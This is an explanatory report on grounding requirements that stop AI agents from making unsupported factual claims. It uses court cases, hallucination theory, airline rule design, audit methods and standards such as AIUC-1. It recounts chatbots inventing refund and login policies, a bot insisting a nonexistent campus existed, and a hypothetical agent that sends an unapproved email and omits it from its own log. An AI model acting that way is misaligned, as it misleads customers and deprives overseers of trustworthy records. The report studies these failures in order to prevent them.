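# Grounding requirements for factual claims by AI agents

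## What is a grounding requirement, and why is one imposed on an AI agent?

A grounding requirement is an organisation's rule that an AI agent may give users a factual claim of any consequence only if a source the organisation has approved supports it. An AI agent here means a system built on a language model that writes text and also takes steps with tools, such as searching a database or issuing a refund. If no approved source supports a claim, the agent leaves it out or passes the matter to a person. The rule matters most when a user will act on the answer, as with a refund deadline, a drug dose or a contract term.

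A grounding requirement adds a check between the agent's draft and the user. The agent searches the approved material and drafts an answer from the passages it finds. A second procedure, the grounding check, then splits the draft into separate claims, compares each one with the source text and marks it as supported, contradicted or not found. Supported claims are sent to the user, and the rest are removed, redrafted or referred to a member of staff.

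### The terms

An imaginary rail company with a customer-service agent will serve for the examples.

- A *claim* is one statement in the agent's output that can be true or false on its own. "Refunds close 24 hours before departure and cost £10" contains two.
- A *high-impact claim* could cause serious loss, harm or a legal commitment if it were false and someone relied on it. The refund deadline qualifies; the colour of the seats does not.
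- An *approved source* is a document, database or tool that the organisation has named in advance as good authority for a given kind of claim: the current fare rules for refunds, the live timetable for departures.
- *Retrieval* means finding passages in a collection and giving them to the model before it answers, as when a search for "refund" adds paragraph 12 of the fare rules to the model's input.
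- A claim is *grounded* when a stated source supports it. The 24-hour deadline is grounded if paragraph 12 gives 24 hours, and it is still false if paragraph 12 is out of date.
- *Escalation* means that the agent hands the question or the draft answer to a person with authority to decide. A passenger asks for an exception after a death in the family, and the agent forwards the request to the refunds desk.

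People use *hallucination* to mean either a false claim stated as fact or a claim stated as fact that the evidence in front of the agent does not support. HKU Business School's *港大經管學院最新發佈* (2025), which tested 37 language models, scored the two separately, as errors about the real world and departures from the given context. Usage elsewhere is looser, and Kalai and Vempala (2023) note in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* that researchers have no clear agreement on what counts. A claim can be a hallucination in the second sense and still be true, for example if paragraph 12 gives a deadline of 24 hours and the agent writes 48, but the company moved the deadline to 48 hours last week.

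### Three disputes over invented answers

The best-known case is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, and the same day Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto and asked its chatbot about the airline's reduced bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that a customer who had to travel immediately, or had already travelled, could claim the reduced rate by filling in a refund form within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The words "bereavement fares" in the reply linked to the airline's own page on the subject, which excluded claims made after travel. Moffatt bought an outbound ticket for $794.98 and, five days later, a return ticket for $845.38, then applied for the refund. Air Canada refused to pay it. A representative conceded in an email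 that the chatbot had given "misleading words", and pointed to the link.

The airline argued before the tribunal that it could not be liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, called this "a remarkable submission". He held that a chatbot is part of a company's website and that the company is responsible for all of it. He also rejected the argument that Moffatt could have found the right rule elsewhere on the site, because customers have no reason to know that one part of a website is accurate and another is not.

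Rivers found negligent misrepresentation because Air Canada owed Moffatt a duty of care and did not take reasonable care to make sure the chatbot was accurate, and because Moffatt reasonably relied on the answer and lost money. This finding is narrower than a rule that an airline must honour whatever policy its chatbot makes up. Rivers set damages at $650.88, the difference between the price of the two flights and their price at the bereavement fare. Interest and fees brought the total to $812.02. Air Canada gave no information about what kind of system the chatbot was, so the decision does not prove that a language model hallucinated. It is still a clear example of an ungrounded answer, because the answer linked to the approved text but contradicted it.

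In the second case, no text existed. *A customer support AI went rogue* (Goldman, 2025) reports that in April 2025, users of Cursor, an AI-powered code editor made by Anysphere, found that it logged them out when they switched between machines. Some wrote to customer support and received an email signed "Sam", which described the logouts as "expected behavior" under a new login policy. eWeek, quoting a since-deleted Reddit post, gave the email's wording of the rule as "one device per subscription as a core security feature". Sam was a bot, and Anysphere had no such policy. The story spread among developers, and some users reported cancelling their subscriptions.

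Michael Truell, a co-founder, apologised on Reddit and wrote that customers were free to use Cursor on several machines. According to The Register's account, reproduced in Slashdot's *Cursor AI's Own Support Bot Hallucinated Its Usage Policy*, the problem was caused by a race condition, a fault that depends on the timing of events, which created unwanted sessions on slow connections. Truell said the company had refunded the user who raised the issue and now labelled AI replies in its support email.

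When the first customers wrote in, Truell's team had not yet traced the cause, so the bot should have replied with something like "I don't know why this is happening; I have passed it to an engineer." A search of Anysphere's policies for a device limit would have found nothing, and under a grounding requirement that alone would have been enough to withhold the claim. Labelling the email as AI-written warns the reader but leaves the false claim in place.

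A Chinese court took a more lenient view of a different product. On 29 June 2025, a user named Liang asked a general-purpose chat application about applying to a university, and the application described a campus that did not exist. Zhejiang Fazhi Bao's *全国首例生成式AI“幻觉”引发侵权之诉* (2026) reports that when Liang objected, further replies repeated that the campus existed and offered 100,000 yuan in compensation if the information proved wrong. After Liang pasted in the university's official admissions material, the next reply acknowledged the error and suggested a lawsuit at the Hangzhou Internet Court. Liang sued there for 9,999 yuan.

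The court dismissed the claim in December 2025, and press coverage followed in January. Neither side appealed. The judgment was still not public in February 2026, when the law firm King & Wood Mallesons summarised it in CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI“Hallucinations* (2026), so the following account relies on that summary and on press reports. The court held that the offer of compensation was not binding, because an AI system has no legal personality and the company had not used it to express any intention of its own. The court also classed the application as a service, so China's strict liability for defective products did not apply. According to Sixth Tone's *AI Developer Not Liable for Hallucination Errors*, a user therefore has to show both fault and actual harm.

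The court set out three duties for judging a provider's fault: to screen strictly for content that the law prohibits, to warn users conspicuously that answers may be wrong, and to use the industry's usual technical measures, including retrieval, to improve accuracy. The company had posted its warnings and used retrieval, so it had taken reasonable care. Liang also produced no evidence of loss. CTILS reports that the court reasoned that a provider facing unpredictable questions from every field cannot feasibly check every output for accuracy. Services in healthcare or psychological counselling face a higher standard.

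Both rulings applied a standard of reasonable care, and neither tribunal required guaranteed truth. But Air Canada was the authority on its own refund rules, so Moffatt had good reason to treat an answer on its website as the airline's own statement. He had also spent money relying on that answer. The Chinese company had no special authority on where a university has its campuses, and its users had been told that answers might be wrong. Most organisations that deploy an agent to speak for them are in Air Canada's position, at least when the agent states their own terms. Unlike the Chinese company, they also deal with a subject narrow enough for someone to list the sources that settle it. Checking every output against approved text is manageable for an application that answers questions about fares, but not for one that takes questions on anything.

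### Why better training does not remove the need

Developers train models to make fewer false claims, but training doesn't guarantee that any single claim is true, which is the hallucination control problem. Suppose an agent makes 10,000 claims a day and 1% of them are false. A customer who acts on one claim can't tell from the error rate whether it is among the 100 false ones. To protect that customer, a control has to act on the specific output.

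Two linked theoretical papers give reasons to doubt that the rate will fall so far that the problem stops mattering. Kalai and Vempala study base models, which have gone through only the first stage of training, where they learn to predict text from a very large corpus. They consider only arbitrary facts, which can't be worked out from any rule, such as what a named person ate for lunch last Tuesday.

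A good predictor is calibrated: the probability it gives to a piece of information matches, on average, how often that information turns up in real text. Some true facts never appeared in training but will appear in future text, so a calibrated model has to leave some probability for facts it has not seen. An old result in statistics, the Good–Turing estimate, supplies the amount. The chance that the next item in a sample is new roughly equals the share of items so far that occurred exactly once. The model cannot tell which of the unseen candidates are true, and the false ones vastly outnumber the true ones, so nearly all of that reserved probability lands on falsehoods. In outline:

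hallucination rate ≥ share of facts seen exactly once − miscalibration − small correction terms

The bound holds even if the training text contains no errors. If half of all posts about people's lunches appear only once in that text, a calibrated model will make up about half of what it generates about lunches.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, extend the result to models that answer questions and that may reply "I don't know". They do it by way of a simpler task: take a pile of statements, half of them valid and half random errors, and sort them, using the model's own probabilities as the test. They prove that

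err ≥ 2 · err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

where err is the share of the model's output that is wrong, err_iiv the share of statements it sorts wrongly, |V|/|E| the ratio of valid statements to possible errors, and δ a measure of miscalibration. A model that cannot recognise valid statements will thus generate invalid ones at about twice the rate. Birthdays show the force of it. For a person whose birthday the corpus never mentions, sorting is close to a coin toss, and there are 364 wrong dates for each right one. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, one should expect a base model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

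Developers then train the base model further, partly to reduce these errors, but some survive. Kalai and colleagues blame the benchmarks, most of which give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one or for "I don't know". On such a test, a guess with a 10% chance of being right scores a tenth of a point on average and "I don't know" scores zero, so a model tuned for high scores learns to guess. Of ten widely used benchmarks that they examined, nine graded answers as right or wrong with no credit for abstaining, and the tenth gave partial credit. In May 2025, they asked an open-source model for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong.

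"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes stating the penalty for errors in each question. The instructions would tell the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds a threshold t, with one point for a right answer, zero for "I don't know" and a penalty of t/(1 − t) for a mistake. At t = 0.9 the model loses nine points for a mistake, so answering raises its expected score only when it is more than 90% sure.

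Applying this reasoning to a deployed agent is open to serious objection, and the best material for the objection comes from Kalai and Vempala themselves. Their theorem concerns arbitrary facts that a model produces from memory, such as someone's lunch or an obscure birthday. It gives no statistical reason for errors about facts that recur in the training data. They concede that these probably include the titles of published articles, which models were notorious for making up. They also write that there is no clear statistical argument that a model must err when it works from a document it has been given, because one can compare the output with the document and filter out the mistakes. Air Canada's rule was in such a document, so on this view the theory explains little about the errors of an agent with the fare rules in its input.

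The 2025 paper partly answers this objection. According to the paper, its analysis covers models that search and retrieve, and the point about incentives plausibly carries over, since a model that has learned to guess has the same reason to guess when a search returns nothing. But a count of benchmarks shows only that the incentive exists, not how much of any model's error rate it causes. The objection still seems right as far as the theorem goes. The error rate of an agent that works from sources has to be measured, because it can't be derived from these bounds.

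The objection mostly supports a grounding requirement. If checking an agent's output against a given document can prevent errors about that document, then the output should be checked, provided that the check is accurate. Kalai and colleagues make a similar point with a toy system that never hallucinates. It uses a database of questions and answers and a calculator, and responds "I don't know" to everything else. A strict grounding requirement moves an agent some way towards that system, making it more reliable but unable to answer questions its sources don't cover.

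### Grounded and true

A claim can be true or false whether or not a source supports it, which gives four combinations. The rail company's agent can produce any of them.

| | True | False |
|---|---|---|
| **Grounded** | "Refunds close 24 hours before departure." The fare rules give 24 hours, and the company applies that deadline. | "Refunds close 24 hours before departure." The fare rules give 24 hours, but the company moved to 48 last week and nobody updated the page. |
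| **Not grounded** | "The Leeds ticket office shuts at six." No approved source gives its hours. It does shut at six. | "You can claim a refund up to 90 days after travel." No approved source contains such a rule, and the company has none. |

A grounding requirement lets an agent give the answers in the top row and blocks those in the bottom row. The Air Canada and Cursor answers both belong at the bottom right, among those the rule is meant to block. The rule also blocks the correct answers at the bottom left. When a passenger asks what time the office closes, for example, the agent either withholds a correct answer or refers a trivial question to a person. An organisation can reduce this problem by approving more sources or by applying the rule only to high-impact claims.

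The top right cell is a harder case. The agent has followed the rule and the check has worked, but the passenger who turns up 30 hours before departure still loses the fare. Both cells in the top row have the same claim and the same source text, word for word, so comparing claim with source can't tell the cells apart. Someone has to check outside the source, by asking the refunds desk or trying to cancel a ticket.

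## How does the wish to avoid hallucinated claims become a rule that can be tested?

An airline, for example, has a support agent that answers questions about refunds. Version 7 of its approved refund policy allows basic fares to be refunded without a fee within 24 hours of booking if departure is at least 7 days away. The airline doesn't want the agent to invent answers about the policy, so someone writes "The agent must not hallucinate" into the specification.

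A tester can't apply that sentence, because "hallucinate" can mean making either a false claim or an unsupported one. If the airline extended the refund period to 48 hours yesterday but hasn't published version 8 yet, the answer "48 hours" is true but unsupported, so it passes under the first meaning and fails under the second. The sentence also leaves open which statements it covers, what the agent should do when it has no answer, and which records would show whether the agent complied.

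A testable rule could require a check outside the agent to compare every high-impact claim in a message with the source approved for that kind of claim before the message reaches a customer. If any of those claims lacks support, the airline's messaging gateway holds the message back. Two people with the same message and policy text can then usually agree on whether the agent broke the rule, though most of the work in writing it is defining the terms.

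### Honesty norms trained into the model

An airline might hope to rely on the honesty norms that AI developers have written. Anthropic's constitution, which describes the character Anthropic aims for in training its Claude models, says that Claude should sincerely assert only what it believes to be true and should acknowledge uncertainty where it matters. OpenAI's Model Spec, the equivalent document for OpenAI's models, prohibits lying and tells models to express uncertainty. The May 2024 version ranked a confident wrong answer as the worst outcome and ranked giving no answer above giving a hedged wrong one. Kalai and colleagues want benchmarks to score answers in much the same way.

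A model can follow these honesty norms by asserting only what matches its learning and still fail a grounding requirement, which tests whether a claim matches a named document. For example, a model trained on dozens of other airlines' refund pages may state a 48-hour period that is consistent with its training but contradicts version 7.

Training and checks also act at different points. Training changes how often a model makes unsupported claims, while a check can stop a particular message. An instruction in the agent's prompt, such as "answer only from the refund policy", is closer to training, because the model may fail to follow it. Prediction Guard, which sells grounding checks, calls prompting "advisory" and its own product "enforcement". It also describes that product as probabilistic, so "enforcement" here means that the check always runs, though it can be wrong. Training still helps,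 because a model that abstains when it lacks an answer gives the check fewer bad drafts to catch.

### Which claims count, and how much is at stake

A testable rule must define what counts as one claim. The grounding check in Google Cloud's *Check grounding with RAG* treats each sentence as a single claim, which is simple but coarse. The sentence "Your basic fare is refundable with no fee, and the money will arrive in three days" makes two claims. Version 7 covers the fee but not when the money will arrive. With one verdict per sentence, the airline must either reject a correct statement about the fee or let through an unsupported promise about timing. The rule should therefore require a verdict on each claim within a sentence.

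Omissions need a rule as well. "Basic fares are refundable" is true of some basic fares, but a customer who flies tomorrow will read it as a promise. So when an agent says what customers can get, it should either state every condition in the policy or have already checked the customer's booking against each one.

The airline then sorts claims by impact. Three tiers are enough:

- *High-impact*: refund terms, and any statement that the airline has paid a refund.
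- *Ordinary*: a false claim would waste a little of the customer's time, for example the name of the menu that contains the cancel button.
- *No factual claim*: greetings, apologies and questions.

Staff should decide in advance which kinds of claim are high-impact. If the agent decides case by case, it may get a refund period wrong and also misjudge how much that claim matters, so the claim goes unchecked. Any unlisted kind should count as high-impact until someone classifies it.

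The size of a single loss is a poor guide to the tier, because an agent can repeat the same mistake to everyone who asks. Few people would call the loss of a £60 basic fare serious, but the Air Canada case shows that even one wrong answer can make a company liable.

### Sources, support and failure

Each kind of high-impact claim needs its own source. The agent must get the refund terms from the refund policy, and the customer's booking time, fare and flight time from the booking database. It needs both sources to say "Your fare is refundable". Neither the model's memory nor the customer's message counts as a source, so if a customer writes "I booked this morning", the agent still has to look up the booking.

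Support can then mean entailment: a passage entails a claim if the passage's being true would make the claim true. Sarkar (2026) asked four commercial systems about the revenue of a fictional company and gave them a short quarterly report that contained the figure. All four answers were plausibly grounded, but they differed materially in how they related to the text. An agent may quote a passage, paraphrase it or infer something from it, and people will disagree about the inferences. The airline can permit arithmetic on dates and times, since whether 3 p.m. today is within 24 hours of the booking is not a matter of opinion. It should forbid inferences from what the text leaves out. Version 7 contains no exception for bereavement, but the agent may not conclude from this either that the airline makes such exceptions or that it refuses them.

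Writing the rule can also expose a fault in the source. Version 7 requires departure to be "at least 7 days away" but doesn't specify whether to count from the booking or the refund request. Suppose a customer books 7 days and 6 hours before departure and asks for a refund 12 hours later. The fare is refundable if the time is counted from the booking, but not if it is counted from the request, when departure is 6 days and 18 hours away. A grounding check can't settle which reading is correct, because the policy's owner hasn't decided. Until the owner decides, the agent should escalate any case where the two readings give different answers.

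When a claim fails, the airline can block the message, have the agent rewrite it, let the agent abstain, or escalate to a person. Microsoft's training material for developers describes a similar choice between silently applying a correction, flagging the response for human review, and blocking delivery. Silent correction is the riskiest of these if nobody checks the result. Suppose the check finds fault with the clause "if departure is at least 8 days away" and software deletes it. The message would then contain a promise to everyone who booked within 24 hours, which is broader than the original error. A corrected message therefore has to go through the whole check again. The rule should also make the gateway treat a claim as unsupported by default if the check times out or the policy database is down.

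### Which records would settle the matter?

Suppose the airline adopts all of this and tells a regulator that its agent makes no unsupported claims about refunds. Whether anyone can verify that statement is the subject of Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*. They borrow from financial auditing, where a practitioner first asks whether the criteria are suitable and the evidence obtainable. On their definition, a claim about an agent is auditable when four elements are fixed before anyone gives a verdict:

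1. the policy, including its version;
2. the actions and the period that the claim covers;
3. the records required, which must be obtainable and have named writers;
4. the decision rule that turns those records into a verdict.

"Our agent is safe" fails before an auditor has opened a single log.

Zhao and colleagues' main example is a firm whose agent emails documents. The firm states that "a person approves every external email". They narrow this to the claim that whenever the agent emailed an attachment to someone outside the firm in March 2026, it complied with version 3 of a policy called P-7. Under P-7, before the agent sends anything, a signed-in person must have approved a grant, which is a specific permission naming the recipient and the attachment. The agent keeps its own log, an authorization server records the grants, and the mail gateway records what went out.

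An auditor can reach three verdicts on such a claim. The claim is *contradicted* if the records establish that even one email it covers broke the policy. It is *supported* if there is evidence that the records include every such email and that each one complied. In all other cases it is *undecidable*, and the auditor names the missing record.

In the example's invented records, the agent's log for one email holds a confirmation that a user clicked in the chat window, but the server's log, which is complete for that time, holds no grant. That single email contradicts the claim for all of March. For another email, the server's log for that hour was lost in a storage migration. A grant may have existed, so the email is undecidable and reporting a violation would be a mistake. The gateway also shows four emails with attachments from the agent's account, while the agent's log has three. The agent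 may have sent the fourth, or a person may have used the same account, so this one is undecidable too.

The fourth email shows why an auditor can't settle the claim from the agent's log alone, and the paper proves this with a short argument. Consider two possible histories of March. In one, the agent sent emails A and B, both approved, and logged both. In the other, it also sent C without approval but logged only A and B. The log is identical in both histories, so an auditor who reads only the log must give the same verdict in both. "Supported" would be wrong in the second history and "contradicted" would be wrong in the first, which leaves "undecidable". An auditor with only the agent's log can therefore never reach "supported" when an unlogged violation is possible.

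Signing the log doesn't help, because a signature authenticates existing entries and can't reveal that one was never written. Zhao and colleagues cite a preprint by Dai and colleagues, *Hearsay* (2026), in which a tamper-evident chain over a log kept by the agent's own software flagged none of 28 planted omissions and fabrications, while a log kept outside that software flagged all 28.

The proof uses an idealised model in which the audited party may leave out actions but never invents them, and independent writers accurately record whatever passes through them. The paper does not test the method on a real agent. I would still trust the central result, because it depends on little more than the observation that an event left out of a record leaves no trace there.

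The more serious limit for a grounding requirement is that, as the paper itself states, its method can't decide semantic rules, whose application depends on what a text means. The paper's example is "discloses no identifying information". "The policy supports every claim in this message" is a rule of the same type. A gateway can record that a message went out at 10:02, but not whether version 7 of the policy entails the message's second sentence.

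The airline can divide its statement into two parts. The first is that every message the gateway delivered from the agent in March had passed a named version of the check, against the source versions in force at the time. Records can show whether this is true. The second is that the check's verdicts were correct, which people who know the policy have to judge by reading a sample of messages. The first part must cover every message, including those with no high-impact claims, because deciding whether a message contains such a claim requires interpreting what it means.

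### The airline's complete rule

| Part | Rule |
|---|---|
| Scope | The rule covers every message from the support agent to a customer. A claim is the smallest statement that can be true or false on its own. |
| High-impact claims | Whether a fare is refundable; the deadline, conditions, fee and amount; any exception; whether the airline has received a refund request or paid it. Unlisted kinds of claim count as high-impact until the rule's owner classifies them. |
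| Ordinary claims | Directions around the website and app, and general descriptions of services. The check records a verdict on these but does not block them. |
| Approved sources | For refund terms, the refund policy, version 7. For the fare type and the times of booking and departure, the booking database, read during the conversation. For requests and payments, the payment system. Nothing else counts. |
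| Support | The source must entail the claim. A statement about what customers can get must include every condition or apply every condition to the customer's booking; if it omits one, it counts as contradicted. Arithmetic on dates and times is allowed. A gap in the policy supports nothing. |
| Contradicted | The agent rewrites the message once from the source, and the check examines the whole message again. After a second failure, the gateway withholds it and escalates the case. |
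| Not found | The gateway withholds the message and escalates the case. The same applies if the check or a source is unavailable, or if two readings of the policy give different answers. |
| Escalation | The refunds desk receives the question, the draft, the failed claim and the passages found. Once the case is in the desk's queue, the gateway tells the customer so in a fixed text. The desk treats the customer's first message as the time of the refund request. |
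| Records | The gateway logs each delivered text, its time and its sender. The check logs a fingerprint of the same text, each claim and verdict, the passage used, and the versions of source and check. Teams that do not run the agent keep both logs. |
| Changes | A new policy version, model, prompt or check triggers a retest before use. |

The desk goes by the first message because escalation takes time, and a customer who writes in the 23rd hour could otherwise lose the refund while waiting for an answer. The gateway logs the sender because staff may write to customers through the same channel, and this ambiguity about the sender made the fourth email undecidable.

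A tester can now write down the expected results in advance. Suppose the customer booked a basic fare three hours ago for a flight in 20 days.

| Claim in the draft | Expected result |
|---|---|
| "Basic fares are refundable within 24 hours of booking if departure is at least 7 days away, with no fee." | Supported by the policy; sent |
| "Your fare is refundable now, with no fee." | Supported by the policy and the booking record together; sent |
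| "Basic fares are refundable within 48 hours of booking." | Contradicted; rewritten and checked again |
| "Basic fares are refundable." | Contradicted, because the conditions are missing; rewritten and checked again |
| "We waive the time limit after a death in the family." | Not found; withheld and escalated |
| "We have paid your refund." | Supported only if the payment system shows the payment |

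Until the airline publishes version 8, the rule would also block the true 48-hour answer from the start of this section. Two testers can now agree on that result, but it doesn't help the customer whose booking is 30 hours old. The number of such cases the agent must pass before the results are meaningful is a statistical question.

### What existing texts require

No public text contains a rule as specific as the airline's. The general ones identify the risk and leave the rule to the organisation.

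The US standards agency NIST uses "confabulation" in its *Generative AI Profile* (AI 600-1, July 2024) to mean "confidently stated but erroneous or false content". The term also covers outputs that diverge from the prompt or contradict earlier statements, so it includes both senses of hallucination. The profile suggests reviewing and verifying the sources and citations in a system's outputs, before deployment and during monitoring. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes the profile as voluntary but a de facto reference.

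FINRA, which oversees US brokerage firms, discusses hallucinations in its *2026 Annual Regulatory Oversight Report*, giving the example of a model that misrepresents rules or client data and so affects decisions. It suggests that firms log prompts and outputs, track model versions and have people review outputs. It also warns about agents that act without human validation and about chains of steps that are hard to trace. The report creates no new legal duties, but firms' existing duties of supervision also apply to AI.

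Singapore's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (January 2026), also voluntary, recommends that organisations set checkpoints where a person must approve the agent's next action, especially if it is high-stakes or irreversible. The framework mostly covers actions, so it fits an agent that is about to pay an exceptional refund better than one that is about to misstate a deadline.

Article 15 of the EU AI Act is binding but covers fewer systems. It requires high-risk AI systems to be appropriately accurate and to perform consistently throughout their life, and providers must declare the accuracy levels and metrics in the instructions for use. Technical standards will supply the details. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) lists a draft on accuracy and robustness, prEN 18229-2, and a supporting draft on methods for evaluating language systems. Zhao and colleagues report that, after an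 amendment of July 2026, the Act's high-risk duties on logging and human oversight apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 for the products covered by Annex I. Article 15 belongs to the same group of requirements and follows the same dates. Answering questions about airline refunds is not an Annex III use, so the airline would ordinarily fall outside Article 15.

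AIUC-1, a private certification standard for AI agents, comes closest to a grounding requirement. It was written by the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a venture-backed startup. AIUC's *Response to Consultation*, submitted to the Financial Stability Board in July 2026, reproduces the text. Requirement D001 is to "implement safeguards or technical controls to prevent hallucinated outputs". Recommended controls include fact-checking mechanisms, flags on low-confidence answers and citations for factual claims. AIUC names three kinds of evidence for the requirement: groundedness safeguards, citations with source attribution, and uncertainty labels. Prediction Guard quotes the standard's description of the safeguards evidence as "code or configuration showing groundedness validation".

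Under D002, expert third parties must test for hallucinated outputs at least every three months. The myctrl.tools catalogue entry for D002, *Third-party testing for hallucinations*, lists it as mandatory. The evidence is an evaluation report covering the risks tested, the method, the findings and a timetable for fixing problems.

The two requirements complement each other. Code or configuration shows that a check exists, but Zhao and colleagues point out that a configuration can show only what an agent could do, while a record of the run is needed to show what it did. The quarterly test supplies evidence about behaviour. The text of D002 sets no maximum hallucination rate, but *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), which declares a conflict of interest over AIUC-1, reports that certification depends on meeting benchmarks in quarterly evaluations.

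Several parts of the airline's rule are optional under AIUC-1 or missing from it. Flagging high-risk outputs for human review (C007) is optional. Logging (E015) is required, but a company "may" choose whether to make its logs tamper-evident, and the standard doesn't require a record by a second writer. The standard doesn't define support, and each company decides which sources count. A company could satisfy D001 with a check that accepted "Basic fares are refundable".

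### Criticism of how AIUC-1 is run

A certificate's credibility also depends on who issues it. In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, cybersecurity executive Lenny Zeltser notes that the standard doesn't define "AI agent", so the vendor decides which system to put forward. The vendor also chooses its own auditor, and auditors compete for repeat business. Zeltser's main concern is that AIUC writes the standard, accredits the auditors, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance that certification makes available. He cites another critic, Zack Korman, who argues that this creates a conflict of interest at every step. Zeltser compares the arrangement to credit rating agencies, which were paid by the companies they rated, contributing to inflated ratings before the 2008 financial crisis.

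AIUC and Schellman agree on how they divide the work. In the press release announcing that it had become the first authorised auditor, Schellman (2026) stated that AIUC conducts the technical evaluations and issues the certificate, while Schellman collects the audit evidence. The "third party" in D002 is therefore independent of the vendor but not of the organisation behind the standard.

AIUC's founders reply that selling insurance gives the company the opposite incentive, because it would bear the losses from a bad agent it had certified. In its submission to the Financial Stability Board, AIUC discloses its commercial interest. It also writes that certificates should never replace an institution's own judgment, and that relying on a few assurance providers can produce "correlated false confidence".

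AIUC partnered in October 2026 with the AICPA, the American accountants' body that governs SOC 2, according to *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* (Bramwell, 2026). SOC 2 is a widely used attestation of a vendor's general controls. The partnership may bring more professional discipline to the audits, but AIUC was still the accrediting body in November, when the accounting firm Sensiba (2026) announced its accreditation after carrying out an audit under AIUC's scrutiny.

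The founders' reply is partly convincing for large losses, but less so for the errors that a grounding requirement is mainly meant to stop. A customer who loses a £60 fare to a wrong answer will rarely complain, let alone bring a claim that reaches an insurer. A buyer learns more from the test report than from the certificate. Zeltser advises buyers to ask for the latest quarterly results and find out exactly which agent, tools, model versions and data flows the audit covered. For the airline's agent, that list should include the version of the refund policy.

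## What makes a source approved, and how can an approved source mislead?

The airline's rule names three approved sources: the refund policy, the booking database and the payment system. To apply the rule, software also has to establish which version of the policy is current, which customers it covers, and what to do when the policy and a database conflict. An organisation can keep these details in a source register, a table with one entry per source. A source then counts as approved for a claim only if its entry covers that kind of claim, that customer and that date.

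### The source register

Two entries from the airline's register might look like this.

| Field | Refund policy | Payment system |
|---|---|---|
| Owner | Head of refunds | Head of finance systems |
| Version | 7 | None; the agent reads it live and logs the time |
| In force | For bookings from 1 March 2026; no end date yet | At the moment of reading |
| Superseded by | Blank until version 8 | Not applicable |
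| Audience and jurisdiction | Individual customers who book on the UK site | All customers |
| May support | Refund deadlines, conditions and fees | Refunds paid, and travel credit |
| Rank | First for refund terms | First for payments and balances; none for refund terms |
| Who may change it | Head of refunds and one deputy | The payment software; finance staff, for logged corrections |

The owner has to be a person or a job role, because someone must settle ambiguities such as whether "7 days away" counts from the booking or the request. The version that applies is the one in force on the booking date, not today's date. A customer who booked in February may still be entitled to the terms of version 6, so the airline can't simply delete old versions.

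### Which source outranks which?

Suppose a customer asks an airline's AI agent how much travel credit she has. A statement the airline emailed her last week shows £60, but the payment system shows £45 because she spent £15 on a seat yesterday. The agent should use the payment system's figure, because that system records each transaction as it happens, while the statement only shows her balance on an earlier day.

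The order is reversed for the refund deadline. The booking database might contain a 48-hour setting because an engineer has prepared it for version 8, and the payment system might show that staff refunded 30 customers after the deadline. But the setting only shows how someone configured the software, and the payments may have been goodwill. The airline decides what customers are entitled to and publishes that decision in the policy. So the agent should state the policy's deadline and report the mismatch to the policy's owner, since either the policy or the conflicting record probably needs correcting.

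A single ranking of all sources would get one of these cases wrong, so the register ranks sources separately for each kind of claim.

Rank also differs from fallback, which determines where the agent looks when the best source has no answer. *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations through Domain-Grounded Tiered Retrieval* (Haque, Mehdi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system with a fixed fallback order. The system answers from the model's memory if a confidence score is high enough. Otherwise it searches trusted archives for the subject, then the open web, and apologises if it still has no answer. That order suits general knowledge, but for refund terms the airline would have to remove the memory and web steps because its rule accepts neither source.

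### Accurate matches that still mislead

An out-of-date page is only one reason a grounded answer can be false or harmful. The simplest reason is an error in the source. A customer on holiday in New York books at 2 p.m. in the airline's app, which saves the time without a time zone. The database treats it as London time, five hours too early. When she asks for a refund 21 hours later, the agent looks up her booking, calculates that 26 hours have passed and wrongly tells her she is too late, even though every step is grounded.

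A source can also be right but meant for a different case. The organiser of a school trip for 30 pupils asks about refunds, and the agent quotes version 7, which covers only individual customers. This mistake is easy to make because retrieval usually ranks passages by how close their meaning is to the question, and documents for similar cases are often nearly identical. *VersionRAG* (2025) gives the example of a developer who asks how stable a certain function is in version 15.14.0 of Node.js, a programming platform. An ordinary search also returns passages about versions 14.21.3 and 16.20.2, and the passage about 16.20.2 marks the function as deprecated. Haque and colleagues found the same kind of error with statistics, where the source gave a figure for another year or used another denominator. In the school trip case, once software has identified a group booking, it can use the register's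 audience field to exclude the individual policy before the search.

An answer may also omit a condition. The airline's rule already rejects "Basic fares are refundable", but a check can apply that rule only to the text it receives, and retrieval systems commonly split documents into short passages. Suppose paragraph 3 of version 8 gives the deadline and paragraph 11 excludes fares bought with a voucher. If the search returns only paragraph 3, the agent can repeat every condition in it and pass the check, but still mislead customers who paid by voucher. The airline can avoid this by giving the agent and the check the whole document when it is as short as a refund policy.

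### Outdated sources

The 24-hour deadline became outdated when the airline changed it to 48 hours without publishing version 8. In *Stale-Document Poisoning*, Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026) tested how outdated documents affect models' answers, using 317 cases from medicine, law, software and platform policy in which official guidance had been reversed. For each model, they kept the questions it answered correctly without any document, then gave it one outdated document and counted how many answers became wrong.

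When the document was simply placed in the input, 30% of a Llama model's correct answers and 37% of a Qwen model's became wrong. When the prompt added "if it conflicts with prior knowledge, follow the dated documentation", the figures rose to 66% and 75%. These comparisons used only about 50 questions per model, and both models date from 2024. But in a newer model, GPT-5.5, a single outdated document made 74 of 83 correct medical answers wrong.

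The added instruction closely resembles a grounding requirement. Under such a requirement, the model can no longer correct an outdated document from memory. This restriction is usually sensible because the model's memory may be wrong too. But the organisation must then use the register to keep outdated documents away from the model, because the grounding check can't catch them.

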